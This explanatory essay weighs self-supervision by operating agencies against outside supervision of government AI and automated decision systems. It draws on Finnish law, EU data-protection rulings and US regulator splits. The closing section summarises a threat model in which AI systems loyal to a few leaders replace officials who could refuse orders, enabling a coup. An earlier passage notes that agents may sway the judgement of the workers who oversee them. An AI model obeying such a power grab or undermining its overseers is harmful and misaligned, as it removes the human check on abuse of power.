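# Supervision of government AI systems by the officials who operate them, and public transparency of the systems' logic

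## Who operates, supervises and answers for a government AI system

Public authorities use computer systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether a family gets child benefit or how much tax someone owes. Some of these systems only apply fixed rules, while newer ones estimate risks from past data or carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Large agencies can decide a high share of cases without any official looking at them. In the Netherlands, computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submit each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020).

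The operator of a government AI system is the public authority that runs it and uses its output, together with the officials who do this work. The supervisor is whoever has the task and the power to check the system, demand changes and stop it. The operator can also be the supervisor, but people disagree about whether it should be. They also disagree about how much of a system's workings the public must see to be able to check how it decides.

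### One claim, from application to decision

Suppose a warehouse closes and one of its workers, Anna, applies for housing benefit. Most countries have the roles in this example, though their names vary. The legislator has passed an act that grants the benefit to households whose "regular income" falls below a limit. The agency head answers to a minister for how the agency applies the act. The agency bought its software from a vendor, whose programmers turned the act into code. Inside the agency, a system owner (the official responsible for one system, its settings and its updates) approved the code before the software went into use.

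Anna, the claimant, fills in a form online. The program fetches her last employer's payments from the tax register, adds them up and compares the total with the limit. That month she received severance pay, a one-off payment, but the programmers had treated every payment from an employer as regular income, so the program proposes a refusal. A caseworker, the official who handles individual claims, sees the proposed refusal among forty others and confirms it. Anna can object to the agency and, if that fails, appeal to a court, which can annul the decision.

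Other people may examine the system without hearing of Anna. The agency's internal auditor samples decisions and reports to the agency head. An outside regulator, such as a data protection authority, can demand documents and inspect the agency. In many countries, an audit office or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about public bodies) can do the same.

### Correcting a case, checking a system, answering for both

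People use "oversight" for several different tasks, so it is easy to promise one and deliver another. Correcting Anna's refusal is case-level supervision, in which someone checks one output against the facts and changes it if it is wrong. The caseworker could have done this, and the court still may. That correction would give Anna her benefit, but the next applicant with severance pay would get the same refusal.

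System-level supervision means checking a system's design, testing, error rates and legality across all cases. Somebody has to count how many refused claimants had received severance pay, find the instruction that caused the refusals, compare it with the act and get it changed. A caseworker with forty refusals on the screen has no time for this and may never have seen the instruction.

Holding the operator to account is a separate task. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. In Anna's case, the agency head might have to tell a parliamentary committee why the agency counted severance pay as regular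 income, and might lose the post over the answer.

Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only handing over information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so that ombudsmen count as forums, because many of them cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at obtaining redress. They often work indirectly, by exposing a fault so that parliament presses the minister, who then presses the agency.

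On this definition, publishing a system's rules does not by itself create accountability. A forum can use the published rules, but publication obliges nobody in particular to read them or ask about them. Accountability is possible inside an agency, since a system owner can answer to the agency head, but the head needs a forum outside the agency.

### Rules, learned models and agents

A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote, usually in the form "if this, then that". The Dutch child benefit and tax systems work this way. Government uses of AI often rely on such rules or on established machine learning, and less often on language models, according to RegFollower's summary of a 2025 study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. An official can in principle point to the rule that led to Anna's refusal, but in practice this can be hard even for specialists. Zouridis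 and his co-authors found the content of the decision rules virtually untraceable in both Dutch systems, because the agencies had kept adding to old software for years.

A learned model's behaviour comes from its parameters, numbers that a training procedure fits to data about past cases. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes one that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses in child welfare screening to combine administrative records into a risk score. People still choose the data, the outcome to predict and the score at which an official should act. But if Anna's agency used a learned model to select claims for a fraud check, an auditor would probably find no line of code about severance pay. The auditor would have to compare results across groups of claimants and notice that people who had just lost their jobs were selected too often.

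A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that uses tools and databases to carry out several steps by itself. It might ask Anna for a missing payslip, read it, look up the act and draft the decision. The steps can differ between claims, so a supervisor needs a record of them as well as the result. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), more than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot agents, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting an agent down. EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* (2026) reports that Google is testing a service with Missouri and the US health department that is meant to leave consequential decisions to employees.

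Agencies may not have enough employees for that. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that staff and contract cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a "human in the loop", a person who stays involved in the work an AI system does. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor networks and tools continuously. He was talking about IT work, not benefit decisions, and an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed with him at the same event. Still, Rojas's proposal amounts to dropping case-level supervision and relying on system-level supervision alone.

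Claimants also use AI tools, which adds to caseworkers' load and leaves them less time to question each claim. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible cases of AI-driven surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions. They report that some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

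### How discretion moved from caseworkers to designers

Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose. Older theory placed it with "street-level bureaucrats", political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how discretion moved away from these employees in two Dutch agencies.

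Officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new act in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer handled the remaining steps. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

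Traffic fines changed faster. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards cameras photographed number plates and a central agency's computers sent out the fines. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit brought the same fine whatever the circumstances.

Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains here, because a program does not take into account what an official might happen to notice, such as an applicant arriving by car. But the discretion had moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who decide what a vague term in a statute means in code. The designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected. In the invented case, whoever decided that severance pay is "regular income" had more power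 over Anna's claim than the caseworker who confirmed the refusal.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and left out teaching, nursing and policing. Later findings complicate the argument somewhat. Research by Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that front-line officials kept some freedom of interpretation, so automation had hidden their discretion rather than moved it. The 2020 update by Zouridis and colleagues found that developers had gained more discretion since 2002, and that data analysts, who look for patterns in agencies' records, had gained a good deal too. Ministers and top managers have kept the formal authority throughout these changes.

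A designer's mistake can affect more people than a caseworker's because it recurs in every case with the same facts. This happened in Australia, where job seekers must complete tasks such as job searches and appointments to receive income support. Until April 2022 the law said the authorities "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. Nobody changed the program that cancelled the payments. It still did so as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and the officials did not weigh the circumstances either. The department's policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. By July 2024, 964 people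 had lost their payments in this way, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful.

An official did consider each person's excuse, but the error occurred in the next step. Santoro calls reliance on such a reviewer the "oversight fallacy", because the reviewer sees the outputs after design choices have already shaped them. Australian law does at least treat a decision by computer as a decision of the department's Secretary, its top official. This matters for claimants because, as the Ombudsman pointed out in a submission to the *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems*, a person can seek review only if the law recognises that somebody has made a decision.

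### Two questions, four arrangements

In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis asked, "Who checks the developers and their systems?" They suggested separate supervision of government computing, through the national audit office or a new authority. They also wanted agencies to put their decision trees and checklists on the internet, so that citizens and interest groups could see how the designers had read the law. An agency could adopt either proposal without the other, so whether a system is separately supervised and whether its decision rules are public are two different questions.

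Arrangements for a government AI system differ in who supervises it and whether the public can see its logic. In a combined arrangement, the officials who operate the system also supervise it. In a separate arrangement, a body that neither runs the system nor answers to those who do supervises it. The system logic is everything that determines how inputs become outputs: rules, parameters, code, model, prompts and thresholds. "Public" and "secret" are the ends of a scale, since an agency can publish anything from a one-page description to the full source code. The grid shows how the severance-pay error would come to light in each arrangement.

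| | Logic public | Logic secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervision combined** | A tenants' group reads the published rules, sees that severance pay counts as regular income and complains to the agency. The system owner, who may have spotted the same thing in the agency's own figures, decides whether to change the rule. | A caseworker or the internal auditor notices that many refused claimants have just lost their jobs, and tells the system owner. If nobody inside notices, the error stays hidden until enough claimants appeal for a lawyer or judge to see a pattern. |
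| **Supervision separate** | An outside inspector tests the program against the act, and anyone who reads the published rules can tell the inspector where to look. The inspector can order a correction even if the agency defends its reading of the law. | An outside inspector with a legal right of access finds the rule and orders the agency to change it. Claimants and journalists cannot find it for themselves, so they depend on the inspector having the time and skill to look. |

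Real arrangements do not fit neatly into the four cells. Courts can hear appeals in all of them, and an agency may supervise its system daily while other bodies, internal and external, check the agency. In the "combined and public" cell, the officials who operate a system also supervise it, and the system's logic is public. Finland's law on automated decisions comes close to this arrangement.

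## The case for supervision by the officials who run the system

The officials who run a system know the work it does, and they are usually the first to hear when it goes wrong. In Anna's case, any experienced caseworker knows that severance pay comes only once. If the agency wrongly refuses fifty people who have just lost their jobs, its staff answer the calls and read the objections. An outside inspector might learn of the refusals a year later, from a sample of files.

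The agency can also act faster than an outside body. Its system owner can suspend a faulty rule the day somebody reports it and send the affected claims to caseworkers. An outside body has to notice the fault, ask for documents, understand them and then persuade or order the agency to fix it.

Responsibility may also be clearer when the officials who run a system supervise it themselves, because they have nobody else to blame for a bad rule. When an agency and an inspector share the supervision, each can assume that the other has checked a rule, and the agency can defend a bad rule by pointing out that the inspector approved it.

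The Finnish government used some of this reasoning in *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill behind Finland's present law on automated decisions. The bill left the legal check of a system's rules to someone inside the authority. The government explained that this person needs the rank to approve the rules and has to understand both the subject and the law. It also expected testing to miss some errors, so it wanted the authority to keep watching the results and, if necessary, switch off the faulty part until someone had fixed it.

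All this assumes that officials' knowledge reaches someone who can use it. Caseworkers know the claimants, programmers know the code and lawyers know the act. In the unlawful Australian cancellations, the policy staff and the lawyers had relied on each other, and all of them worked for the operator. An agency that supervises itself therefore has to decide which official checks what. Australian agencies now name officials who are accountable for their use of AI, while Finland sets out the duties themselves in an act of parliament.

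### How Finland came to want a responsible official

*Virkavastuu automaattisista hallintopäätöksistä* (Siivonen 2023), a law thesis on liability for automated administrative decisions, points out that Finnish authorities make millions of decisions a year without human involvement. For a long time, no general law allowed them to do this.

Under section 118 of the Finnish constitution, officials are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. This is called *virkavastuu*, or official liability. Anyone who has suffered a wrong or a loss through an unlawful act can demand the official's punishment and claim damages. This liability is difficult to apply when a computer refuses a claim, because it is hard to say which official has acted.

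In 2018 and 2019 the Finnish parliament received four bills that would have let particular agencies decide cases automatically. The Constitutional Law Committee, the members of parliament who check bills against the constitution, found the limits on automation too vague in all four. Its opinions on the Finnish Immigration Service discussed liability in the most detail. The committee first considered the idea that the experts who set the rules, and who had the real power to change them, already acted under official liability, and found this too indirect. A later bill made the agency's director-general liable instead, which the committee called artificial because nobody could tell which acts the director-general would answer for. It told the government to stop proposing rules for single agencies and to examine the question for the whole administration.

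On 20 November 2019 Maija Sakslin, a deputy to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, found the Tax Administration's automated procedure unlawful. No sufficiently precise legislation supported it, and nobody had properly worked out how it fitted with good administration, taxpayers' legal protection and official liability. The Tax Administration's internal rules put a "process owner" in charge of instructions, planning and monitoring, but Sakslin considered them too general to show what that person was liable for. Sakslin (2022) later told the Ministry of Finance that she had found it regrettable how widely the Tax Administration had introduced automation without a proper inquiry first.

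The Chancellor of Justice, who also supervises the legality of official acts, reached a similar conclusion about the Social Insurance Institution in April 2021. The institution had answered that its documents always showed which unit and employee were responsible. The Chancellor replied that the chain from one employee's act to one wrong decision could become so long that in practice nobody would be liable.

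These rulings left the government with a problem. Finnish criminal law punishes an official only for breaching a duty based on a provision or an order, and an automated decision involves no such duty if no official makes it. The government responded by creating duties to check the system, which moved liability from the individual decision to the checks before and after it. If the law requires one particular official to check the rules before launch and another to monitor the results, each performs an official act and can be liable for doing it badly.

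### What the act requires, section by section

The new duties form chapter 6a of the Public Information Management Act. They appear in Finland's statute book as *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) and took effect on 1 May 2023. Authorities that already used automation had 18 months to comply. (The English translation, Ministry of Finance, Finland's *Act on Information Management in Public Administration* (2019), is older and lacks the chapter.)

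A parallel chapter in the Administrative Procedure Act lets a computer decide a case only if nothing in it calls for individual judgement, or if an official has already judged whatever does. Every automated decision must also follow "processing rules", which the law defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. Hallintovaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*, the report of parliament's Administration Committee on the bill, concluded that this requirement in practice excludes AI systems that learn, since no person draws up their parameters.

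The exclusion covers only the final decision, so an authority may still let a learned model assist the official who prepares a case. If a model marked Anna's claim as suspicious but an official made the decision, chapter 6a would not apply. The chapter therefore does not cover the situation where automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, matters most.

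**Section 28a** requires the authority to write down who is responsible for each of the chapter's duties. The authority must also document the processing rules clearly and completely, so that it can show that the rules are lawful. In particular, the documents must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, how it establishes the facts and hears the person concerned, and how it gives reasons for a decision or why it may omit them. Each document must be dated and identify its approver, who must check that the content is lawful. For at least five years after a decision, the authority must be able to show which rules produced it and where a person took part. Anna's agency could trace her refusal to a particular rule and to whoever had approved it.

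Section 28b applies before launch and to any later change to the procedure. It requires the authority to make sure that the procedure matches the approved documents and that its letters use good, clear language, and to name a person responsible for quality assurance. This separates mistakes in the documents from mistakes in the programming. If the documents counted severance pay as regular income, the approver should have noticed the conflict with the act. If the documents excluded severance pay and the programmers counted it anyway, quality assurance is at fault.

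Once the system is running, Section 28c requires the authority to monitor whether its automated decisions are correct and to name a person responsible for this and for handling errors. If somebody discovers an error that may affect the content of decisions, the authority must act without delay and document the error, its effects and the correction. The Administration Committee explained that this can mean asking the supplier to repair a technical fault, while a fault of substance may require the authority to change the rules.

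**Section 28d** requires a deployment decision before launch. It must contain at least:

- the reasons, including the conditions for using automation and the provisions that the authority has applied
- a list of the documents behind the decision
- the planned launch date and the date of the decision
- the identity of the decision-maker
- a contact address for questions

The authority makes a new deployment decision if a change requires it to reassess the conditions for automation. It does not need to do so when it makes a yearly index adjustment or repairs a technical fault. Nobody can appeal against a deployment decision itself, but people can challenge it when they appeal against an automated decision about them.

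Section 28e requires the authority to publish on its website the deployment decision and an explanation of where it uses automation, on what grounds, and what this means for people's rights. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the authority must also state in each automated decision that it is automated and where to find the deployment decision. Section 28e does not require the authority to publish the processing rules themselves. People can request them, but openness law may allow the authority to withhold some parts, such as inspection thresholds.

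Section 28f requires the authority to ensure, based on a risk assessment, that suitable technical measures keep the data current and correct. Section 28g extends criminal official liability to employees of public bodies who carry out the chapter's duties but are not civil servants.

### What parliament took out of the bill

The government had proposed a stricter law. The Constitutional Law Committee objected that the bill was unclear about liability and too technical and detailed. The Administration Committee then shortened it considerably.

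| | Government's bill (2022) | Act (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before launch** | The authority must test the procedure with suitable methods and test data, and record the results. | The authority must make sure that the procedure matches its documents, by whatever means it chooses. |
| **After launch** | The authority must follow an approved quality control plan. | The authority must monitor quality, but needs no such plan. |
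| **Deployment decision** | A second official prepares and presents the decision and shares liability for it. | The act does not require a presenting official. |
| **Outside check** | The Information Management Board assesses deployment decisions. | The board has no such task. |

The last change matters most for who supervises. The board works alongside the Ministry of Finance, and the government appoints its members for four-year terms. Under the 2019 act, it could demand information from authorities and point out their failures, but it could not order corrections. The Administration Committee considered the assessment of deployment decisions unnecessary once the chapter was simpler, and noted that the board could still issue recommendations. Courts, the Ombudsman, the Chancellor of Justice and the data protection authority kept their powers. But no body outside the agency has the regular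 task of examining deployment decisions, so the law parliament passed is closer to self-supervision than the government had intended.

The shorter text also fits poorly with the reason for the reform. The government had wanted precise duties because criminal liability needs them. The act does not expressly require officials to test a system before launching it. If an official launched one untested, a prosecutor would have to show that the official's other checks fell short of "making sure", which is a vaguer standard.

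### One deployment decision

The State Treasury (Valtiokonttori), a central government agency, uses automation to impose fees on employers who have neglected to insure their workers against accidents. *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotto tapaturmavakuutuksen laiminlyöntiasioissa* (2024) is its deployment decision for this procedure. The agency makes 3,000 to 4,000 decisions on such fees a year, and most of them impose the fixed minimum. In the agency's view, having officials handle these one by one is neither sensible nor possible.

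A case begins when the Workers' Compensation Center, the body that coordinates accident insurance, applies for a fee. The State Treasury then writes to the employer and invites an explanation. If the employer replies in writing, an official takes over the case; otherwise, the decision is automated. An employer who is charged a fee can appeal to a specialised appeal board, but an official at the State Treasury first reviews the case and may correct the decision. The agency says it uses neither AI nor statistical models for this.

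A division director and a leading lawyer signed the decision. It does not name the people responsible for quality assurance and monitoring, and the act does not require it to. The main text says only that the agency has a process for each. The processing rules, including the explanation of how the procedure avoids discrimination, are in an annex that the published file does not include. Readers can therefore learn when decisions are automated, but cannot check how the system applies the law. If Anna's agency published a decision like this one, she would learn that her claim had been refused automatically, but not that the system had counted severance pay as regular income.

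The State Treasury had used the procedure since October 2018, so it needed a deployment decision within the 18-month transition period to keep using it. The decision is dated 4 November 2024, a few days after that period ended, and its text describes the procedure as applying until 31 October. This may be just a drafting error. But the government had explained in its bill that an automated decision made without a deployment decision contains a procedural error, so the gap could matter for any fee imposed in those days. Anyone can notice the discrepancy because the agency published the document, but nobody outside the agency is responsible for looking for it.

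The procedure also shows a weakness in the argument that operators see faults first. The computer decides only the cases of employers who did not answer a letter, and some of them may not answer the next letter either. If the computer gets their cases wrong, the agency may hear few complaints, and its officials will find the error only if they deliberately review cases no one has complained about.

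Other agencies tell the public about as much or less. Finland's Legal Register Centre explains in *Automated decision-making* that it makes a separate decision for each type of matter it automates and refers cases that do not meet the conditions to a person. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, still promises on its English page to publish its deployment decisions "within the transition period", though it may have since published them in Finnish.

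### Does liability make officials careful, or make them hide errors?

Finland's reform relies on the idea that people check more carefully when they are responsible for the check. Officials who must approve a set of rules as lawful have a reason to read them closely and to refuse approval if they cannot understand them. Clear duties also protect these officials. A lawyer whose manager wants to launch a half-finished system can point to section 28a and say that she is not allowed to approve it yet.

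But the same liability gives officials a reason to keep quiet about errors. Suppose the official who approved the income rule at Anna's agency learns six months later how it affects severance pay. Section 28c now requires a record of the error and its effects, which may show that she approved an unlawful rule. The duty to act covers only errors that may affect the content of a decision, and the agency needs a new, public deployment decision only if the change affects the conditions for automation. Officials at the agency judge both questions, so she has ways to make the problem look smaller. If they treat the correction as a technical repair, future claimants will get the right answer, but the people the agency has already refused may never hear about the error.

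Safety researchers in fields such as aviation and medicine have long warned that staff who expect punishment report fewer mistakes, leaving the organisation without the information it needs to prevent the next one. They also point out that failures in complex systems tend to have several causes, and that an inquiry may stop too early once it has found someone to blame. In the case of the Australian cancellations, for example, a prosecutor looking for one guilty official could have missed the misunderstanding between two groups of staff.

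How much this matters depends on what an official risks, and in Finland the risk looks modest. According to the government's bill, a breach of duty is a crime only if it is intentional or negligent and, taken as a whole, more than minor. The public body pays damages first, even if nobody can trace the error to a particular employee. Officials owe nothing for slight negligence, and when they do owe damages, the courts usually reduce the sum. An official who reports an honest mistake therefore has fairly little to fear. Hiding it is riskier, because ignoring a known error is a deliberate breach of section 28c.

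That comparison favours honesty only if somebody else might discover the error. If discovery is unlikely, the official is safer staying silent, however mild the penalty for the original mistake. Periodic outside inspections would make discovery more likely, but parliament removed the only regular outside check from the bill. Personal liability therefore seems more useful alongside outside inspection than in place of it.

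There is little evidence on how Finnish officials have responded. The bill's chapter on liability covers who can be responsible, but not whether liability changes what people report. The error records under section 28c could help answer that question, but the act does not require authorities to publish them.

### Agents and the departments that use them

Finland's law suits systems whose rules a person can read and approve. A language-model agent has no complete list of such rules, so approving it once before launch gives less assurance about what it will do later. Someone has to watch it while it works, which strengthens the case for supervision by the officials who operate it.

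Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies are ready for this. They interviewed six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility handled most supervision of the agencies' digital projects, and some could veto a project. Only one official knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

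The specialist units became involved when a project started, used a new kind of data, added a feature, or moved from prototype to wider use. After they gave approval, people generally did not treat supervision as a continuing task. Several officials described the relationship with these units as adversarial, with long rounds of changes before approval. Some project teams scaled back their plans in advance to avoid trouble. Interviewees said projects went better when experts from different units sat on a joint steering team from the start.

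Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will make this way of working impractical. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 claims a day and one in a hundred raises a question about data protection. The data protection unit, which used to review a few projects a year, would then receive twenty questions a day. They conclude that supervision has to move towards the operating departments, with some coordination from the centre. Department staff would need tools that describe the agent's actions in the language of their work, while technical teams would need separate tools for error rates and logs.

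The study is small, and its authors warn against applying its findings directly to other countries. They found their interviewees through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinates, so the sample probably over-represents people who want AI projects to succeed. A data protection officer might describe the same "adversarial" process as catching problems in time. The interviews mostly concerned ordinary digital projects, and the conclusion about agents is an inference from them.

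Some of the findings count against the conclusion. The officials reported that colleagues outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw supervising imperfect tools as one more burden. Moving supervision to the operating departments would give it to these same people. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that an agent may influence the judgement of workers who both use and oversee it, including the judgement they need to notice its mistakes. They therefore want to keep some central oversight, and suggest that specialist departments could test agents before launch and audit them from time to time.

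## The case for supervisors outside the operating agency

The officials who run a system may be the first to learn of its faults, but they also have the most to lose if others find out. People who want a supervisor outside the agency argue that even honest officials find it hard to look for errors that will cost them money and damage their reputations, and that someone with no stake in the system should find it easier.

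### What an error costs the agency

Suppose Anna's agency has counted severance pay as regular income for two years and has wrongly refused 3,000 people about €1,500 each. If the system owner reports the error, the agency owes €4.5 million, its caseworkers must reopen 3,000 files and its head must explain the error to the minister. If the system owner says nothing and one claimant in fifty appeals, the agency pays €90,000. The people who would gain from a correction are outside the agency, and most of them don't know that the refusal was unlawful. An outside inspector loses nothing by reporting the error. The sums at stake can be far larger, as they were after Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for raising welfare debts automatically.

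The money an agency has already spent also pushes managers to keep a system, though it should not affect the decision because the agency cannot get it back. A manager who scraps a €20 million system seems to have wasted the money, while one who keeps it can ask for another year to fix it. Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* warns that such sunk costs may distort an agency's judgement of whether a system works, and that a risk assessment can easily become a formality because managers also want to cut budgets and look innovative.

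The agency also produces most of the figures by which others judge it. If it counts an error only when the program departs from the approved rules, all 3,000 refusals count as correct because the program followed them. The agency could then report an error rate near zero to parliament without lying. Someone who compared the rules with the act would get a very different figure, but would need access to the rules to do so.

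An agency can appoint internal critics, but they work for the people they criticise. According to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, agency leaders in the US security services too often sideline their own civil liberties offices, and determined agency lawyers can interpret safeguards away. The article's examples come from surveillance and watchlists, where much is secret and the people affected can seldom sue. Internal critics may fare better at a benefit agency, which has to deal with appeals and journalists.

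Outside supervisors have interests of their own. An inspector who approved a system last year has a reason not to find fault with it this year. If the public blames inspectors for every scandal but never for a delay, inspectors may also block systems that would have helped people. The argument for separating supervision from operation is strongest when the supervisor did not approve the system.

### No one judges their own cause

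Lawyers have an old rule for this kind of conflict, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, or "no one may be a judge in their own cause." In the early 1600s the London College of Physicians could fine people who practised medicine without its licence, and it kept half of each fine. It fined and jailed Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge-trained doctor. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke held that the college could not be both judge and party.

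The rule against judging one's own case applies even without proof that anyone acted badly. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a decree by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won the case. The Lords did not believe that the shares had influenced him, but he should not have heard a case in which he had a financial interest. By the same reasoning, a critic can object to system owners supervising their own systems without accusing them of misconduct.

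However, the rule governs who decides a dispute, and it has never stopped agencies from reconsidering their own decisions. Anna's first objection, for example, goes to the agency that refused her. It is usually enough in law that an independent court can hear the case afterwards. But courts hear only the cases that people bring, and people don't challenge a rule they haven't noticed. Supporters of outside supervision therefore have to extend the principle from deciding disputes to checking systems. EU data protection law already does this for personal data.

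### "Complete independence" in EU law

Each EU country must have an authority that monitors how organisations use personal data, and this authority must act with "complete independence". In Germany, state governments could scrutinise the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany argued that these authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that the governments were merely making sure the authorities followed the law.

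The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this in *Commission v Germany* (2010). It held that a supervisory authority must be free from any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the government's. A government may have an interest in how a company handles data. It may be the company's partner in a project, want to use the company's database to collect taxes or catch criminals, or favour a firm that matters to the local economy.

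The mere risk of government interference was enough for the CJEU, which did not ask whether any had occurred. The court reasoned that an authority might show "prior compliance" by adjusting its decisions in advance to what the government would accept. The court also required the authority's decisions to be above suspicion.

Germany's most serious objection was that, in a democracy, officials who can intervene in people's affairs should take instructions from a minister who answers to parliament, because an authority that nobody can instruct seems unaccountable. The court replied that parliament can define the authority's powers and require it to report, that parliament or the government can appoint its leaders, and that courts can review its decisions. In Bovens's terms, the authority must still explain itself to forums, even though no superior can instruct it.

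The judgment concerned the supervision of companies. Germany already had separate commissioners for data protection in public bodies, and they answered only to their parliaments. But the court's reasoning applies at least as strongly to public systems, because a government certainly has an interest in a system it runs itself, whereas it only might have one in a company's database. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, now requires supervisors to be completely independent. In 2014 the court also ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's term early.

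Still, a data protection authority would be of limited use to Anna. It can examine whether her agency is allowed to fetch records of her payments from the tax register and whether those records are accurate. But whether severance pay is "regular income" is a question of benefit law, which the authority may well leave to others. The EU's AI Act also creates supervisory authorities, but only for the systems it covers.

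### A supervisor on the agency's payroll

The GDPR also requires public authorities and many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors from inside whether the organisation follows the law. The officer may be an ordinary employee, but the employer may not tell the officer how to do this task or dismiss the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

One such officer, at the German chip manufacturer X-FAB Dresden, also chaired the company's works council, which represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the state's data protection commissioner. He sued to keep the post, and the company argued that the two roles conflicted.

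In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that a data protection officer may have other duties, but not ones that involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data. The officer has to review those decisions independently, which is impossible for the person who made them. National courts must judge each case on its circumstances, including the organisation's structure. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided that the chair of the works council could not also serve as data protection officer.

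At Anna's agency, the system owner who decides which registers the program consults cannot also serve as the data protection officer, but a lawyer from another department probably could. The officer can advise, monitor, and cooperate with the outside authority, but cannot order the agency to stop. EU law therefore allows an internal check if the checker did not make the choices under review, and adds an outside authority with stronger powers.

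The CJEU also ruled that Germany may forbid employers to dismiss a data protection officer without just cause, even for reasons unrelated to the officer's work. But that protection must not keep an officer with a conflict of interest in the post.

### Splitting two American regulators

The United States has twice broken up an agency because it promoted or sold an activity that it also regulated. The first was the Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 had to both encourage a private nuclear power industry and license the industry's reactors. By the early 1970s, critics, including scientists at its own laboratories, argued that it had played down doubts about the reactors' emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

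The split freed the safety regulator from having to promote the industry, but many of its staff came from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. The regulator had also failed to spread the warning from a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water. At Three Mile Island a similar valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake.

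The reform also left out the government's own nuclear weapons plants. These passed to the energy agency and then to the Department of Energy, which ran them and also supervised their safety. By the late 1980s, serious contamination had been discovered at several of the plants. Congress did not address the conflict of interest until 1988, 14 years after the reform, when it created an outside safety board for the plants. The board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. The weapons plants are a closer parallel to government AI than the power stations are, because the government operates them itself.

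The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil and gas companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, then divided the service. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October, and a year later leasing and safety went to separate new bureaus.

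After this, the head of safety was no longer responsible for selling leases. But all three bodies answered to the same secretary, and because he had divided the service by his own order, a successor could reunite it. The inspectors' lack of training and resources was a separate problem. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

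Other reforms followed both accidents, so it is hard to tell how much the splits themselves improved safety. They did remove a conflict of interest, but the new regulators still needed enough money and expertise, and someone still had to pass on the warnings.

### When nobody is left to refuse

The danger discussed so far is that officials overlook or hide mistakes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a more extreme one, in which a few leaders use AI to seize control of a state. It points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press. If AI systems loyal to one person replace them, this check on the leader's power is lost.

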